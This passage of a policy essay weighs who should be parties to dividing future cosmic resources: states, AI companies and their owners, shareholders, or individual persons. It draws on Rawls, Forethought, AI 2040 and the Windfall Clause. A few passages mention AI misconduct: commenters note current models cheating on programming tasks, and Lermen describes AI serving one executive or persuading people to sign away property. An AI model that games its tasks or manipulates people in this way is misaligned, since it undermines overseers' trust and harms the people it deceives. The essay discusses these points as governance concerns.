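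A liberal people, in Rawls's sense, has a reasonably just government that its citizens control through elections. Its citizens share what John Stuart Mill called "common sympathies", and it is willing to offer other peoples fair terms and to honour them. States as traditionally conceived pursue their own power and wealth, and claim the rights to wage war for their interests and to treat their populations as they please. Rawls denies them both rights. He admits some non-liberal peoples, provided they respect human rights, don't attack others and have a decent system for consulting their members. He excludes a "benevolent absolutism", which respects human rights but gives its people no meaningful part in political decisions. Many present governments would fail these tests, possibly including one of the two whose consent matters most for AI.

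*Rawls's framework for global justice* (2011) finds two reasons for starting from peoples in an earlier version of Rawls's argument: the theory has to start somewhere, and peoples organised by governments already exist all over the world. In the later book, Rawls adds that land tends to deteriorate unless a definite agent is responsible for it and bears the loss if it neglects it, and that a people acting through its government can be that agent. This is persuasive for farmland and rivers, but not for a galaxy that nobody has reached, which won't deteriorate without an owner.

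Cosmopolitans reply that groups matter only because of the persons in them. As Mikalsen (2019) reports, Thomas Pogge holds that individual human beings are the ultimate units of concern and that every living person has this status equally. Critics of Rawls compare citizenship of a rich country to an inherited caste privilege, since nobody chooses where to be born (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *International Distributive Justice*). Charles Beitz argued in 1979 that Rawls's own method should apply to the whole world. One way to do this was to represent every individual, but Beitz thought that even representatives of states would insist on redistributing natural resources, because none of them could know whether their own country had any. His argument suits space resources well, since nobody today can claim to have earned them.

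Pogge argues against Rawls in more detail in *The Incoherence between Rawls's Theories of Justice*. Rawls counts only the interests of individuals within a society, but only the interests of peoples between societies. He describes the second original position as "fair to peoples and not to individual persons", and defends this focus on peoples partly as a way to accommodate non-liberal societies. Pogge answers that, by Rawls's own account, those societies also care about their members' good, so their representatives could give it at least some weight.

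Two of Pogge's other objections are relevant to a long-lasting division. First, Rawls rejects free bargaining as the basis of a domestic economy because the rich can use their bargaining power to shape the rules in their favour, yet he largely accepts it between peoples. Second, his representatives in the domestic case choose a standard by which later citizens can revise their institutions, but in the international case they choose the rules themselves. Fixed rules may suit later circumstances badly, and they bind generations who had no part in choosing them. A treaty that permanently assigned galaxies would have the same fault on a much larger scale.

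Other critics accept more of Rawls's method. Buchanan (*Rawls's Law of Peoples*, 2000) finds it plausible to let representatives of peoples choose the principles between states, but thinks they would choose quite different ones once they considered that global institutions also affect how people fare. Beitz (*Rawls's Law of Peoples*, 2000) treats Rawls's view as a serious challenge to cosmopolitanism because it might support many of the same policies from more conservative premises.

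The cosmopolitans seem right about whose interests should count, but that doesn't mean every person has to be a party. Mikalsen himself holds that respect for persons' rights requires state sovereignty. States could sign the agreement on their citizens' behalf and still satisfy Pogge, if their shares were proportional to population and each state had to divide its share fairly. The requirement to divide shares fairly would be hardest to enforce against the governments most likely to break it.

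### Who gains and who loses

Ruling groups, like the family in the earlier example that kept its country's share, gain the most from representation by state. Even an elected government can trade away things that matter mainly to people who didn't vote for it.

Citizens of small states do well if every state gets an equal share, provided their rulers pass the wealth on. The United States and China do well under almost any formula that reflects what each could take without an agreement, and they might not need one if they could reach a deal between themselves.

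The losers include peoples without a state. Pogge complains that Rawls never explains which groups count as peoples, and mentions the Kurds, the Sami and the Maori among hundreds that live within a state dominated by others or are spread across several states. There are perhaps 30 to 40 million Kurds, mostly in Turkey, Iran, Iraq and Syria. Equal shares per person would give them 75 to 100 million galaxies. If each state received an equal share instead, the 10,000 people of Tuvalu would get 104 million, and the Kurds would depend on what four other governments chose to give them. People who are citizens of no country would have no government to ask. If shares were set by population, a census might count them towards a state's share, but the state would have no obligation to pass any of it on to them.

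Representation by state also rewards secession, as the earlier example of the citizen who became a fourth party showed. If each seat came with 104 million galaxies, many regions would seek independence to gain a seat, and existing states would have a strong reason to refuse them recognition.

### Sharing before anyone leads

Forethought's proposal needs only two parties, the United States and China. They would agree on a fixed division of future resources before either knew which of them would gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to take everything.

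Timing matters because both sides lose by waiting. With even odds in the earlier race example, the Nash solution gives each side 5,000 units. Suppose they wait a year, after which one side will have a 90 per cent chance of winning, but neither knows yet which side it will be. The Nash solution will then give the favourite about 8,850 units and the other side about 1,150. If they wait, each side therefore has an even chance of getting either amount, which it values the same as a guaranteed 3,190.

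An early agreement also has to hold when one side pulls ahead. Forethought suggests that the two powers grow at the same pace and be able to see what the other has, so that neither could win through a single breach and each could respond to a small one. Both would also have to care enough about the future to resist a quick gain. The START treaties used satellites and inspections to let each side check the other's arsenal. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defences so that each side stayed open to retaliation, and the two powers might likewise keep some means of disabling each other's AI. AI enforcers like those described earlier could also help. If the agreement still proved too fragile, the two powers could limit it to a few years or to certain resources.

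Much of this machinery doesn't exist, and an agreement made early enough to be attractive would depend on methods with little testing behind them. Plan A tries to reduce the problem by starting with chips. Inspectors from each country would watch the other's factories and data centres, and the AI Futures Project estimates that they could locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips. It also estimates that a cheat would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage with the remaining 1.5 per cent. If those estimates are right, an agreement on chips would give the two powers some years in which to work out how to enforce a division of everything else. (AI 2040 deals with the galaxies at a later stage, partly by auction.)

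Forethought also thinks an agreement would benefit people outside the two governments. If both powers survive, people could compare their systems, and those with different values could trade, whereas a single winner might impose one ruler's values on everybody. This may not reassure the other 191 members of the UN much, since the agreement would promise them nothing. While the race continues, both rivals have a reason to offer smaller countries something in return for their support.

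### An autocrat's share

A critic objected in 2026 that such plans could give an autocrat power forever. If China received a fraction of the universe and could do whatever it liked there, a dictator might have arbitrary power over as many as 10^52 future people. The critic conceded that a dictator might not use the resources for anything especially harmful, but found the arrangement alarming even if those people's lives were worth living. A well-enforced agreement would make the problem worse, because it would stop outsiders from intervening.

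A deal between states may be the best one available. *Introducing Plan A* calls the agreement with China the linchpin of the whole plan, because the United States won't slow its own AI development while it expects China to continue. China's leaders have similar worries about AI and believe they are behind, so an enforced tie would suit them. They would have little reason to sign an agreement that removed them from power. Without their signature, the likely result is a race that China might win or that either side might lose control of.

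How much the agreement adds to an autocrat's prospects depends on the split. If the United States and China each have an even chance of winning everything, an equal division leaves China's expected share at a half. It removes both the chance that an autocrat gets everything and the chance that an autocrat gets nothing. If the United States has an 80 per cent chance, the Nash solution gives China 21.5 per cent, hardly more than the 20 per cent it could expect from racing. An equal division would give China 50 per cent, which would make the critic's objection much stronger. All of this assumes that an American victory would keep the future out of an autocrat's hands, which is far from certain when one government, or one person in it, holds unchecked power.

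The agreement could also restrict what each side does with its share. Rawls thinks no government has a right to unlimited autonomy over its own people, and a treaty could forbid torture or guarantee that people may leave. But a ruler would want something in return for each restriction, and the other power would have to enforce it without starting the war the agreement was meant to prevent. A ruler would probably accept a right to leave more readily than free elections, but that right would help people little if their government controlled every ship they could leave on.

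## Companies and their owners as parties

The ships might also belong to a company. SpaceX builds rockets and develops AI. AFP's *All in on Musk, SpaceX's self-declared 'dream weaver'* (2026) reported that Elon Musk would control more than 82 per cent of SpaceX's votes after its stock-market listing in June. A treaty between states would bind SpaceX only through the American government. If companies were parties in their own right, Musk could in effect sign for SpaceX.

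A company can take part in dividing the future in three ways. It can be a party in its own right. It can hold assets that grow in value, which makes its owners beneficiaries. If it develops AI, it can also write the rules its systems follow, and those rules may determine whether anyone's share is worth having.

### Whom the company acts for

In an ordinary company, the shareholders are the principals. They elect a board, the board appoints the managers, and the profits belong to the shareholders. At the leading AI companies, control has become separate from ownership.

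Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, went public in November 2026 with a share structure that Lichtenberg (2026) describes in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The seven co-founders jointly hold a single share that carries 50.1 per cent of the votes and no right to profits. Public shareholders have the other 49.9 per cent, so they cannot outvote the founders. Another special share lets the five trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust elect a majority of the board. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders will largely run the company, that they and the employees together can overrule the trust, and that the trust will take over once enough founders have left. If Anthropic were a party, its principals would therefore be the seven founders for now and the trustees later.

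Much of the money would go to others. According to Lichtenberg's *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (2026), Amazon owns 14.6 per cent of Anthropic and Google 13.4 per cent, all in non-voting shares. They are beneficiaries with no formal say, but they have influence because they rent chips to Anthropic and resell its models.

The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit, controls OpenAI. *Who Owns ChatGPT?* (Pritchard, 2026) puts the foundation's stake at 26 per cent and Microsoft's at 27 per cent, but only the foundation appoints the board. The principal is therefore a charity, which is supposed to act for the public. So far the public has received little of the money. The foundation's holdings were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, and it gave about $41 million in grants that year, roughly 0.02 per cent of the total (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Foundation Held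 About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights*, 2026). A stake in a private company is hard to spend, so the grants may grow.

When a company develops an AI, the principal is whoever can change its specification, the document that sets out how the AI should behave. In *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, suggests that the government check whether, under these specifications, an AI should listen to its parent company or to the United States in a conflict. He thinks a polite letter from the White House could get the wording changed now, with "cosmic ramifications" later. Amazon owns billions of dollars of Anthropic stock but has no vote on the wording of Anthropic's specification.

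### The case for a seat

An agreement does little good if people who could wreck it haven't signed. Companies run the most capable AI systems and employ the people who know how to train them, so a government that promised to slow down or share its AI would need the companies' cooperation.

Companies can also decide quickly. The United States needs two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty, whereas four of Anthropic's seven founders can settle almost any shareholder vote.

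Companies can also make promises that a court will enforce. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, whether or not it uses the computing power. No court could hold the United States or China to a promise in the same way. But this advantage lasts only while states can make companies obey their courts, and a company strong enough to seize star systems might not have to obey. A division among companies that strong would be as hard to enforce as one among great powers.

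Companies' control over AI is a good reason to get them to accept rules about it. It's a much weaker reason to give their owners a permanent share of everything, since a government could impose the same rules through a law or a licence.

### Companies as a basis for shares

Owners could easily gain seats by cloning their companies, because anyone can register a company in a day, while founding a state is hard. Musk, for example, could separate SpaceX's rocket business from its AI business and control two seats instead of one.

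Companies also own parts of one another. Suppose Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and SpaceX were the only parties and had equal weights, so that each received 5 billion of the 20 billion reachable galaxies. Google's owners would get 5 billion through Google and about 670 million more through Anthropic. Amazon would get about 730 million without being a party, which is seven times what each UN member would get if all states had equal shares. Musk would control as many galaxies as 48 states would get under that equal division.

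Weighting companies by market value would remove the reward for splitting, because two halves of a company are worth about as much as the whole. But it would divide the future by wealth, and few people own much stock. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) reports that in 2023 the richest 1 per cent of American households owned 54 per cent of the public stock held by households, while the poorest half owned 1 per cent. If galaxies were allocated in proportion to those holdings, the average household in the top 1 per cent would get 2,700 times as much as the average household in the bottom half. Ownership of private start-ups is typically even more concentrated.

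Companies are also subject to states. Allmind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026) reports that in August a federal court in California found that the Department of War's supply-chain designation of Anthropic was unlawful retaliation. Anthropic still needed one branch of the government to protect it from another. If American companies were parties alongside the United States, Washington would have some power over all of their seats, and other countries could reasonably complain that it was bargaining through several parties.

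### Shareholders as heirs to the galaxies

Shareholders might end up owning much of space even if no company were a party to the division. Trammell and Patel explain how, starting from the relationship between capital and labour.

At present, capital and labour complement each other. A worker with two hands gains little from a third hammer, so as the rich accumulate capital, the return on it falls and wages rise. In developed countries, capital has historically received between 20 and 40 per cent of income. If machines could do every job, extra machines would be productive without extra workers. Returns would then stay high however much capital people accumulated, and nearly all income would go to its owners.

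Small differences in saving would then compound. If two families start with equal wealth and both earn 10 per cent a year, but one reinvests 90 per cent of its income and the other 70 per cent, the thriftier family will be about six times as rich after a century and about 10,500 times as rich after five centuries. Today a poor family can catch up by working, and an heir who squanders a fortune can get a job. With full automation, neither would be possible. Rich investors can also earn higher returns, partly because they can buy into private companies that small savers can't.

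Trammell and Patel conclude that, without strong redistribution, almost everything would eventually belong to those who were richest when automation arrived, or to their heirs, especially those who saved most and invested for the long run. When Patel shared the essay with his readers, he wrote that the descendants of the most patient and sophisticated AI investors would control all the galaxies. According to The Currency's *The connections that turned a precocious teen into the fallen Nostradamus*, the investor Leopold Aschenbrenner used to tell people at San Francisco dinner parties that he wanted to buy galaxies.

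Share prices do not seem to reflect this belief. The public offering valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion. If the company were to receive 5 billion galaxies, that valuation would amount to $300 per galaxy, even if the rest of its business were worthless.

As a remedy, Trammell and Patel favour a steep tax on capital, coordinated between countries. Space makes that harder, because machines could operate productively outside any country's territory. A state that declined to tax capital might also attract so much that the state soon outgrew the rest of the world combined, and other countries would then struggle to pressure it.

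### The dispute over property rights

Simon Lermen replies in *On Owning Galaxies* that property is only as secure as the power behind it. The Aztecs were rich, but the Spanish had better weapons and took their gold. A chief executive whose AI obeyed him alone probably wouldn't step down just because the board had a legal right to remove him. If there were many AIs, they might agree to respect one another's property, but humans wouldn't be parties to that agreement. An AI that honoured every human contract could still persuade people to sign everything away. Lermen also sees no reason why an AI that cared about humanity would preserve whatever distribution of wealth existed when it took over.

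Alexander answered in the comments. He accepts that nobody gets anything if AI pursues goals its makers didn't intend. But if its makers succeed in controlling it, he thinks there is a strong possibility that it will follow the spirit of the company's specification. He expects the specification to resemble an employer's instructions to a good remote worker: serve the users, don't break national law, and defer to some kind of corporate board. A chief executive who wanted to replace these instructions with "obey me" would have to get past the company's safety researchers, its shareholders and the government. Money and property could then survive the transition, partly because nobody would have time to replace them.

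Other commenters pointed out that current models cheat on programming tasks, which suggests that they haven't absorbed their specifications deeply. Alexander replied that he was describing how people control AI today, and that if humanity survives, it may be because somebody got that form of control to work fully. Lermen added that companies write these specifications for chatbots. The documents mostly cover how a model should avoid misuse, and they offer little guidance for a system that could take over the world.

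One commenter asked whether a whole company, and not only its chief executive, might turn its AI against everyone else. Alexander's safeguards look weakest in this case, because the staff and shareholders would stand to gain and only the government would be left to object.

Even if Alexander is right, shareholders might not inherit the galaxies. An AI that obeyed national law would also obey a law that taxed or capped their holdings, and Alexander finds it "pretty likely" that governments will step in and that taxes will eventually even out wealth. An AI that ignored the law would have no reason to respect shareholders' property rights. Shareholders would therefore inherit the galaxies only if AI obeyed the law and legislatures never used it against the richest of them. In *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, Alexander calls rule by a few oligarchs a "tiny shoreline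 of possibilities" between annihilation and abundance for all.

### The Windfall Clause

Companies could keep producing while many more people shared in the gains. O’Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020), in *The Windfall Clause*, proposed that AI companies sign a binding contract to give away part of their profits if those profits ever become enormous compared with the world economy. The money would go to a distributor, an organisation that signs the contract on the other side and spends or passes on what it receives. They sketched these rates:

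| Annual profits as a share of world output | Share owed on profits in that band |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Over 10% | 50% |

As with income tax, each rate applies only to the profits within its band. A company with profits equal to 2 per cent of world output would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1 per cent of world output, 1 per cent on those between 0.1 and 1 per cent, and 20 per cent on the rest. That comes to 0.209 per cent of world output, or about a tenth of its profits. In an example set in 2060, a company that earned $5 trillion would give away about $488 billion.

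The promise costs a company little while such profits are unlikely, and it may win goodwill from employees and governments. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that American law would therefore let directors sign it despite their duty to the company. It is easiest to sign before anyone knows who will win, as is a deal between two rival powers.

The rising rates would give companies a reason to split. Two companies with profits of 1 per cent of world output each would together owe 0.018 per cent, less than a tenth of what they would owe as a single company. O'Keefe and colleagues would apply the contract to a signatory's affiliates, so that the signatory couldn't avoid payment by moving profits to a subsidiary. The rule would also have to cover legally independent spin-offs with the same shareholders.

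Profits are also a poor measure of who is gaining control of the future. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's cash flow for the first half of 2026 at $3.9 billion, far below 0.1 per cent of world output, which is more than $100 billion, so a company worth $1.5 trillion would owe nothing. A company that took possession of star systems without selling anything would also owe nothing. O'Keefe and colleagues mention a version that depends on market value, and another in which the company issues new shares to a non-profit. The second would suit space resources better, because the non-profit would own part of whatever the company acquired. CIP's *Predistribution over Redistribution* objects that the clause takes effect only after AI has concentrated wealth to an extreme degree. By then a company might also be powerful enough to ignore the contract.

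OpenAI once had a stricter rule, under which its first investors could earn at most 100 times what they had put in and any further profit was to go to its non-profit. The company has since restructured, and the non-profit now holds shares and rights to more. A company can more easily revise a promise to its own parent organisation, so whoever distributes the money under a Windfall Clause would need to be independent of the company.

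O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether the money should be divided equally among states or among persons, a choice that greatly affects how much Tuvalu and India would each receive.

### Sharing the capital itself

A Windfall Clause that pays in cash spreads income but leaves the owners in control. Epoch AI's taxonomy, by Trammell and Anson Ho, orders the main proposals for universal redistribution by how much control over capital they give individuals.

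| Scheme | What people receive | Who controls the capital |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Gifts | The present owners |
| Universal basic income | Regular cash from the government | The present owners, subject to tax and regulation |
| Sovereign wealth fund | Dividends from a public fund | The government, as a shareholder |
| Universal basic capital | Assets of their own, such as shares | Citizens, as shareholders |
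| Universal basic capital with kill switches | Assets, and a device that can shut them down | Citizens, directly |

(Universal basic services, in which the government provides such things as food and housing free of charge, resemble a basic income paid in goods.)

Philanthropy does little to spread control, as Anthropic's seven founders illustrate. Each owns about 240 million ordinary shares and has pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity. Together, the pledges are worth about $112 billion at the offer price. But each founder could give away 98 per cent and still keep a say over the controlling vote.

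A basic income depends on the government's willingness to pay it. Some people fear that governments would become less willing once citizens' labour was worth little and they could no longer strike. Trammell and Ho think this may be too pessimistic, since rich countries already support many people who don't work, especially the elderly. A sovereign wealth fund would give the public more security in one respect, because it could collect dividends and vote its shares wherever a company moved, perhaps including space.

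Universal basic capital would let citizens do the same without going through the government, but only if their shares came with real votes. Citizens with ordinary Anthropic shares would receive any dividends but could not outvote the founders, an arrangement not much better than a basic income. Bostrom's plan to open AGI companies to investors worldwide has a similar weakness, and it also favours people who can afford to invest. One commenter would accept the plan only if it massively diluted or redistributed existing holdings. By comparison, Anthropic's public offering raised $81.3 billion, only about 5 per cent of the company's value.

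Kill switches would give people the firmest control. Each citizen would own particular machines and could redirect them, shut them down or destroy them, much as workers can stop a factory by going on strike. Trammell and Ho admit that the idea sounds cartoonish and would carry immense risks if done badly, and they offer it mainly to show how far control could go. If enough ordinary people held enough switches, the economy could run only with their continuing consent, and they would be close to being parties themselves.

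## Persons as parties

People could also become parties without a switch that stops machines. A treaty could name each of the roughly eight billion people alive as a party and give them all equal weight. Under the linear assumptions used earlier, each person would get about two and a half of the 20 billion reachable galaxies, whatever country they lived in or companies they owned.

Making persons the parties would help people who do badly when states are the parties, such as Indians and Kurds. Citizens of Tuvalu would lose nearly all their advantage, and shareholders would get no more than anyone else.

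Taken literally, the proposal needs eight billion signatures. If 99.99 per cent of people were willing to sign, 800,000 would still refuse, some of them in the hope of a better offer. Most proposals of this kind therefore keep the equal claims but drop the individual veto, so that governments sign and each person receives a claim. (AI delegates that bargained for each person might restore something closer to individual consent.)

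### The argument for equal claims

The argument for making persons the parties starts from the cosmopolitan view that groups matter only because of the persons in them. Its second premise is that nobody did more than anyone else to create unclaimed resources. If a stronger claim must rest on having done more, everyone starts with an equal claim to a distant galaxy.

Even if groups matter only for their members' sake, some groups want to hold property together, and dividing it into individual shares can harm them even when the shares are equal. The Dawes Act of 1887 broke up the land of Native American tribes into individual plots. Tribal holdings fell from about 138 million acres that year to about 48 million in 1934, partly because owners sold their plots and partly because the government sold the land that was left over. If a people's members received individual claims to galaxies, they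 could still pool them, but only if all of them wanted to and none had already sold.

The premise about creation looks safe, since nobody made the galaxies. But a galaxy is useless until someone can reach it, and the people who build and pay for the probes might ask for more than an equal share. Builders would have a good case for this on the Moon. Salter reports that SpaceX's stock-market filing describes lunar factories that make satellites out of local materials, and such a factory would owe most of its value to the people who designed and financed it. But if Armstrong and Sandberg are right that six hours of the Sun's output could be enough to start settling the whole reachable universe, the people behind the probes could receive many times their costs and still leave almost everything to divide.

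If nobody deserves more of the galaxies than anyone else, the galaxies could be divided equally or left undivided and open to everyone. *Two commons, one pattern* (Wood, 2026) compares the Outer Space Treaty with the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius's 1609 argument that nobody could own the sea because it was too vast to possess and too abundant to exhaust. Both treat a place that no person created as open to everyone, without dividing it. Wood warns that such places tend to end up with whoever arrives first with the means to use them. Grotius's reason for leaving the sea open doesn't apply to galaxies, since a few fast settlers could in principle exhaust the supply. Dividing the galaxies in advance would at least protect latecomers.

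People could also divide only part of what they can reach. In a piece of fiction from What We Owe the Future, humanity leaves alone the third of galaxies with at least a 1 per cent chance of developing advanced life and divides the rest equally among twelve billion people. With 20 billion galaxies in total, each person would get about 1.1.

### People who could block the deal

Dividing resources equally among persons ignores differences in power. Suppose that a country with 4 per cent of the world's people could seize half of all resources by force, that everyone else could keep 20 per cent, and that the fighting would destroy the remaining 30. The country would refuse an equal division, which would give it only 4 per cent. Suppose instead that each side kept what it could secure by force, and the 30 per cent saved by avoiding war was divided equally among all persons. The country would then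 get 51.2 per cent, and each of its citizens would have about 25 times as much as each foreigner.

A defender of equal claims can answer that a robber's strength doesn't weaken the victim's right to the purse. That is correct as a point about justice, but it won't persuade the powerful to sign an agreement. As with a population formula between states, they are most likely to accept equal claims before anyone has a clear lead, or if they want little that a large share could provide.

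An offer to living people might not have to include the whole universe. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's launch post, who would rather let a well-intentioned superintelligence decide what to do with space, said they would be surprised if it took 100 per cent of the universe to win political support. Eight billion people might agree to divide a tenth of it and leave the rest for later.

Governments would also argue about whether shares should depend on population at all. In AI 2040, countries agree to cap the number of robots each may have, and the review *Plan A by AI 2040* expects this to be the hardest part of the deal to negotiate. A per-person limit would reduce China's lead over the United States, while the United States would object to caps based on how many robots each country already had. The review finds no obvious compromise. A rule that divided galaxies by population would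 favour China, which has about four times as many people as the United States.

### AI 2040's plan for the galaxies

The AI Futures Project published AI 2040 in July 2026, with an epilogue and a supplement, the Space Governance Plan, on how people might divide space. In the scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2040, and delegates with superintelligent assistants then negotiate a treaty about the cosmos. The authors list the supplement under "speculative analysis". According to *Introducing Plan A*, they kept this material out of the main text because they worried that descriptions of galaxy auctions would put off policymakers in Washington.

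Everyone receives a ticket worth, on average, about a ten-billionth of the reachable universe, or two galaxies. People may sell their tickets, including for assets on Earth. The epilogue also describes a plan to give a tenth of the resources to people who have behaved altruistically. The authors discuss making people wait before they may sell, though they find even that somewhat paternalistic. They also consider releasing the resources in stages: 10 per cent now, 10 per cent in a century, 10 per cent in a millennium and so on.

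The authors accept that some people would buy other people's galaxies, so wealth held before AGI would influence who controls space. Everyone would still be rich by 2026 standards.

A few universal rules would bind all owners, including bans on slavery and torture. The AI Futures Project concedes that superintelligent AI might need to think hard to define torture, for example about what makes an experience bad and whether a painful experience is acceptable if a very good life depends on it. One commenter asked why an AI able to answer such questions shouldn't first work out what an ideal civilisation would look like and let the delegates negotiate afterwards. A co-author replied that people should hand most of these problems to AIs by then, and that the scenario's details, which include the ticket scheme, are meant to show what a solution might look like.

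A person who owned two galaxies would need more protection than a state does, because they would have no army. Forethought's nightwatchman, the AI guard aboard every probe, would stop settlers from seizing other people's property, causing suffering on an astronomical scale or running experiments that might destroy the universe. It would probably have to watch every large industrial facility in its star system. One bug could disable all the guards if they shared a design, but using many designs would make it more likely that at least one was faulty. Forethought would probably oppose the idea if nobody could guarantee that the guards would enforce only these narrow rules. That condition is demanding, and if it weren't met, a person's claim to a distant galaxy would depend on the neighbours' goodwill.

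Critics also object that the reward for altruists would teach people to do whatever the judges measured, and that someone who expects the distribution of wealth to freeze has a stronger reason to get rich than to be good. The paper raises a similar concern about dividing the future by bargaining power, which might lead people to jockey for position during the intelligence explosion when they should be cooperating to reduce its risks.

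Equal claims also go to people regardless of what they believe. One commenter objected to giving large parts of the universe to religious fundamentalists and other fanatics. Another answered that mutual tolerance has worked better than religious war, and that few dogmas stay the same for more than a couple of thousand years. A third pointed out that a believer could tell an AI assistant to keep them faithful forever, and that others might do the same to prove their loyalty. If that happened, past changes in belief would be a poor guide to the future. But limiting claims to people with acceptable beliefs would require someone to judge beliefs, and every faction would want that role.

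### Equal claims for sale

A tentative estimate from early 2026 puts the market price of an average galaxy at the equivalent of $250 to $25,000 invested in the stock market today. The top of the range is the world's total assets, about $500 trillion, divided by 20 billion galaxies. At the bottom, all the galaxies together would cost 1 per cent of those assets. If they sold for less, whoever was in power a thousand years later would probably declare the auction unfair and reverse the sales.

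At these prices, each person's equal claim to 2.5 galaxies would be worth between $625 and $62,500. Someone with a billion dollars could buy the claims of 16,000 people at the highest price, or 1.6 million people at the lowest.

One commenter on AI 2040 doubted that more than a small minority would sell, because there might not be enough money on Earth to tempt the rest. That is plausible if the price is $25,000 a galaxy, since $50 trillion, a tenth of the world's assets, would buy only a tenth of the galaxies. But at $250 a galaxy, $5 trillion would buy all of them. How concentrated ownership became would therefore depend heavily on how little the least interested holders would accept.

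The estimate assumes that people can invest today and keep their share of the world's wealth until the auction. Small savers may earn less than the average return, in which case the very rich, or AIs, could outbid nearly everyone. Today's capital might also stop being scarce if advanced machines could build almost anything from raw materials and instructions. A probe that reached the outermost galaxies could no longer return to Earth, so people who wanted to stay in touch with the rest of civilisation would bid less for those galaxies.

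Handing out equal claims and letting people sell them has a discouraging precedent. In the 1990s, ordinary Russians received vouchers for shares in state companies. Most sold them cheaply, and within a decade control had passed to a few people. Some of the pressure to sell would be weaker in AI 2040. Many Russians sold during an economic collapse and had little idea what their vouchers were worth. *Introducing Plan A* describes a citizen's dividend that reaches $1.6 million per person per year by 2035, and people would have AI advisers to tell them what a galaxy is worth. But a well-advised person with a large income might still sell. Houses by the sea on Earth are scarce, and someone who never means to leave Earth might gladly trade two galaxies for one.

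If both sides want the trade, it isn't obvious that anything has gone wrong, but there are two reasons for concern. First, resources may extend life as well as provide luxury. A thousand galaxies contain about a thousand times as much usable energy as one, so their owner could keep a mind running for roughly a thousand times as long. A seller who thinks about the next century might badly misjudge what a galaxy will be worth to them in a billion years. Second, the buyers would pay with wealth from before the division, so old inequalities on Earth would help decide who owns resources that nobody on Earth created, which equal claims were supposed to prevent. In *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, Alexander describes a future in which a few immortal trillionaires control most of the cosmos for eternity, and says that this may feel "weird and bad" even if the poor live like kings.

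The law could forbid people to sell their claims. Many countries already ban the sale of kidneys, and Americans can't sign away their Social Security benefits. But the ban would also have to cover thousand-year leases, loans secured on a galaxy and promises to run it as someone else directs, because these can amount to a sale. A ban that broad would prevent neighbours from pooling their galaxies for a shared project. Supporters doubt that the resources would go to waste, because an owner could mine them and send the output home. That might work for an asteroid, but not for the outermost galaxies, because nothing from them could ever reach Earth.

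A waiting period before people could sell would give them time to learn what they owned. But someone who can't sell for fifty years can still promise today to sell when the period ends, so courts would have to refuse to enforce such promises. Politicians can also shorten the wait. The Dawes Act barred most owners from selling their plots for 25 years, but in 1906 Congress allowed officials to release people from the restriction early, and many of those released then lost their land through sales or unpaid taxes.

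Staged release deals with haste differently, by leaving most of the resources unassigned at first. Forethought also recommends delaying decisions about space. Ord estimates that about three galaxies become unreachable each year, so waiting a thousand years would lose only about 3,000 out of 20 billion. But the intervals between releases can't keep growing. If each release came ten times as late as the one before, the tenth would come after ten billion years, when most of the galaxies would be out of reach. Another proposal would allocate everything within 1,000 light years first and the rest in later shells, but the first sphere would contain only a small part of the Milky Way.

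The main objection to staged release is that the winners of the first round could use their winnings to dominate later ones. They might take over the body that runs the rounds, or raise large numbers of loyal descendants to collect claims. Even so, staged release looks better than a permanent ban on sales, because people could correct a mistake made in one round before the next. Barring people from selling a small minimum share would add some security with little downside. A person who sold everything except a tenth of an equal claim would still have tens of billions of stars.

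### Causes that everyone values and nobody pays for

Dividing resources among billions of owners could also leave little for moral public goods, which are outcomes that many people value on moral grounds but that each person acting alone would spend little on.

Suppose that a thousand people own one galaxy each and all care about relieving suffering, wherever it occurs. A person who keeps c galaxies for private use gets utility ln c from them, plus 0.01 for every galaxy that anyone devotes to the cause. Giving up a thousandth of a galaxy lowers the giver's private utility by about 0.001 and adds only 0.00001 through the cause, so nobody gives anything. But the other 999 people benefit from the gift too, so total utility would keep rising until each person had given away all but a tenth of a galaxy.

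| Who owns the thousand galaxies | Private use | The cause |
|---|---|---|
| A thousand people, with no agreement | 1,000 | 0 |
| A thousand people, with a binding agreement | 100 | 900 |
| One person | 100 | 900 |

Under the agreement, each person loses 2.3 in private utility and gains 9 from the cause, so everyone is better off by 6.7. A single owner with the same tastes would give away 900 galaxies without any agreement, because after the first hundred, each additional galaxy would add less utility through private use than through the cause. The numbers are invented, and if people cared a tenth as much about suffering, they would devote nothing to it even under a perfect agreement. A single owner also might not care about it at all, while at least some of a thousand people almost certainly would.

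The thousand owners could sign a contract to give, but each would prefer to leave signing to the others. One person who stays out while everyone else gives keeps 2.3 in private utility and loses only 0.009 through the cause. The contract could be written to take effect only if all thousand sign, so that anyone who refused would lose the whole gain of 6.7. This might work for a thousand people, but among eight billion someone would always refuse out of spite or principle. If 95 per cent were enough, people who expected the contract to pass anyway could stay out.

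Distance would make such contracts harder to enforce. In Forethought's example, Earl on Earth spends resources on things that Andy in the Andromeda galaxy values, and Andy agrees to run copies of Earl in return. If Andy cheats, Earl won't find out for about two million years. A nightwatchman in each galaxy could enforce the contract locally.

Owners could also vote to tax themselves, as citizens do for most public goods today. Forethought suggests that the nightwatchmen might collect the tax, and notes that a little evasion would do little harm, unlike a lapse in guarding against the end of the universe. A tax would solve the free-rider problem, but it would make some people pay for causes they reject. If half the owners wanted to relieve suffering and half wanted to preserve untouched wilderness, including the suffering of its animals, each half might vote to tax the other. The problem of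 moral public goods is therefore a good argument against leaving individual owners without a common government, but only a weak argument against equal claims.

### Who counts as a person

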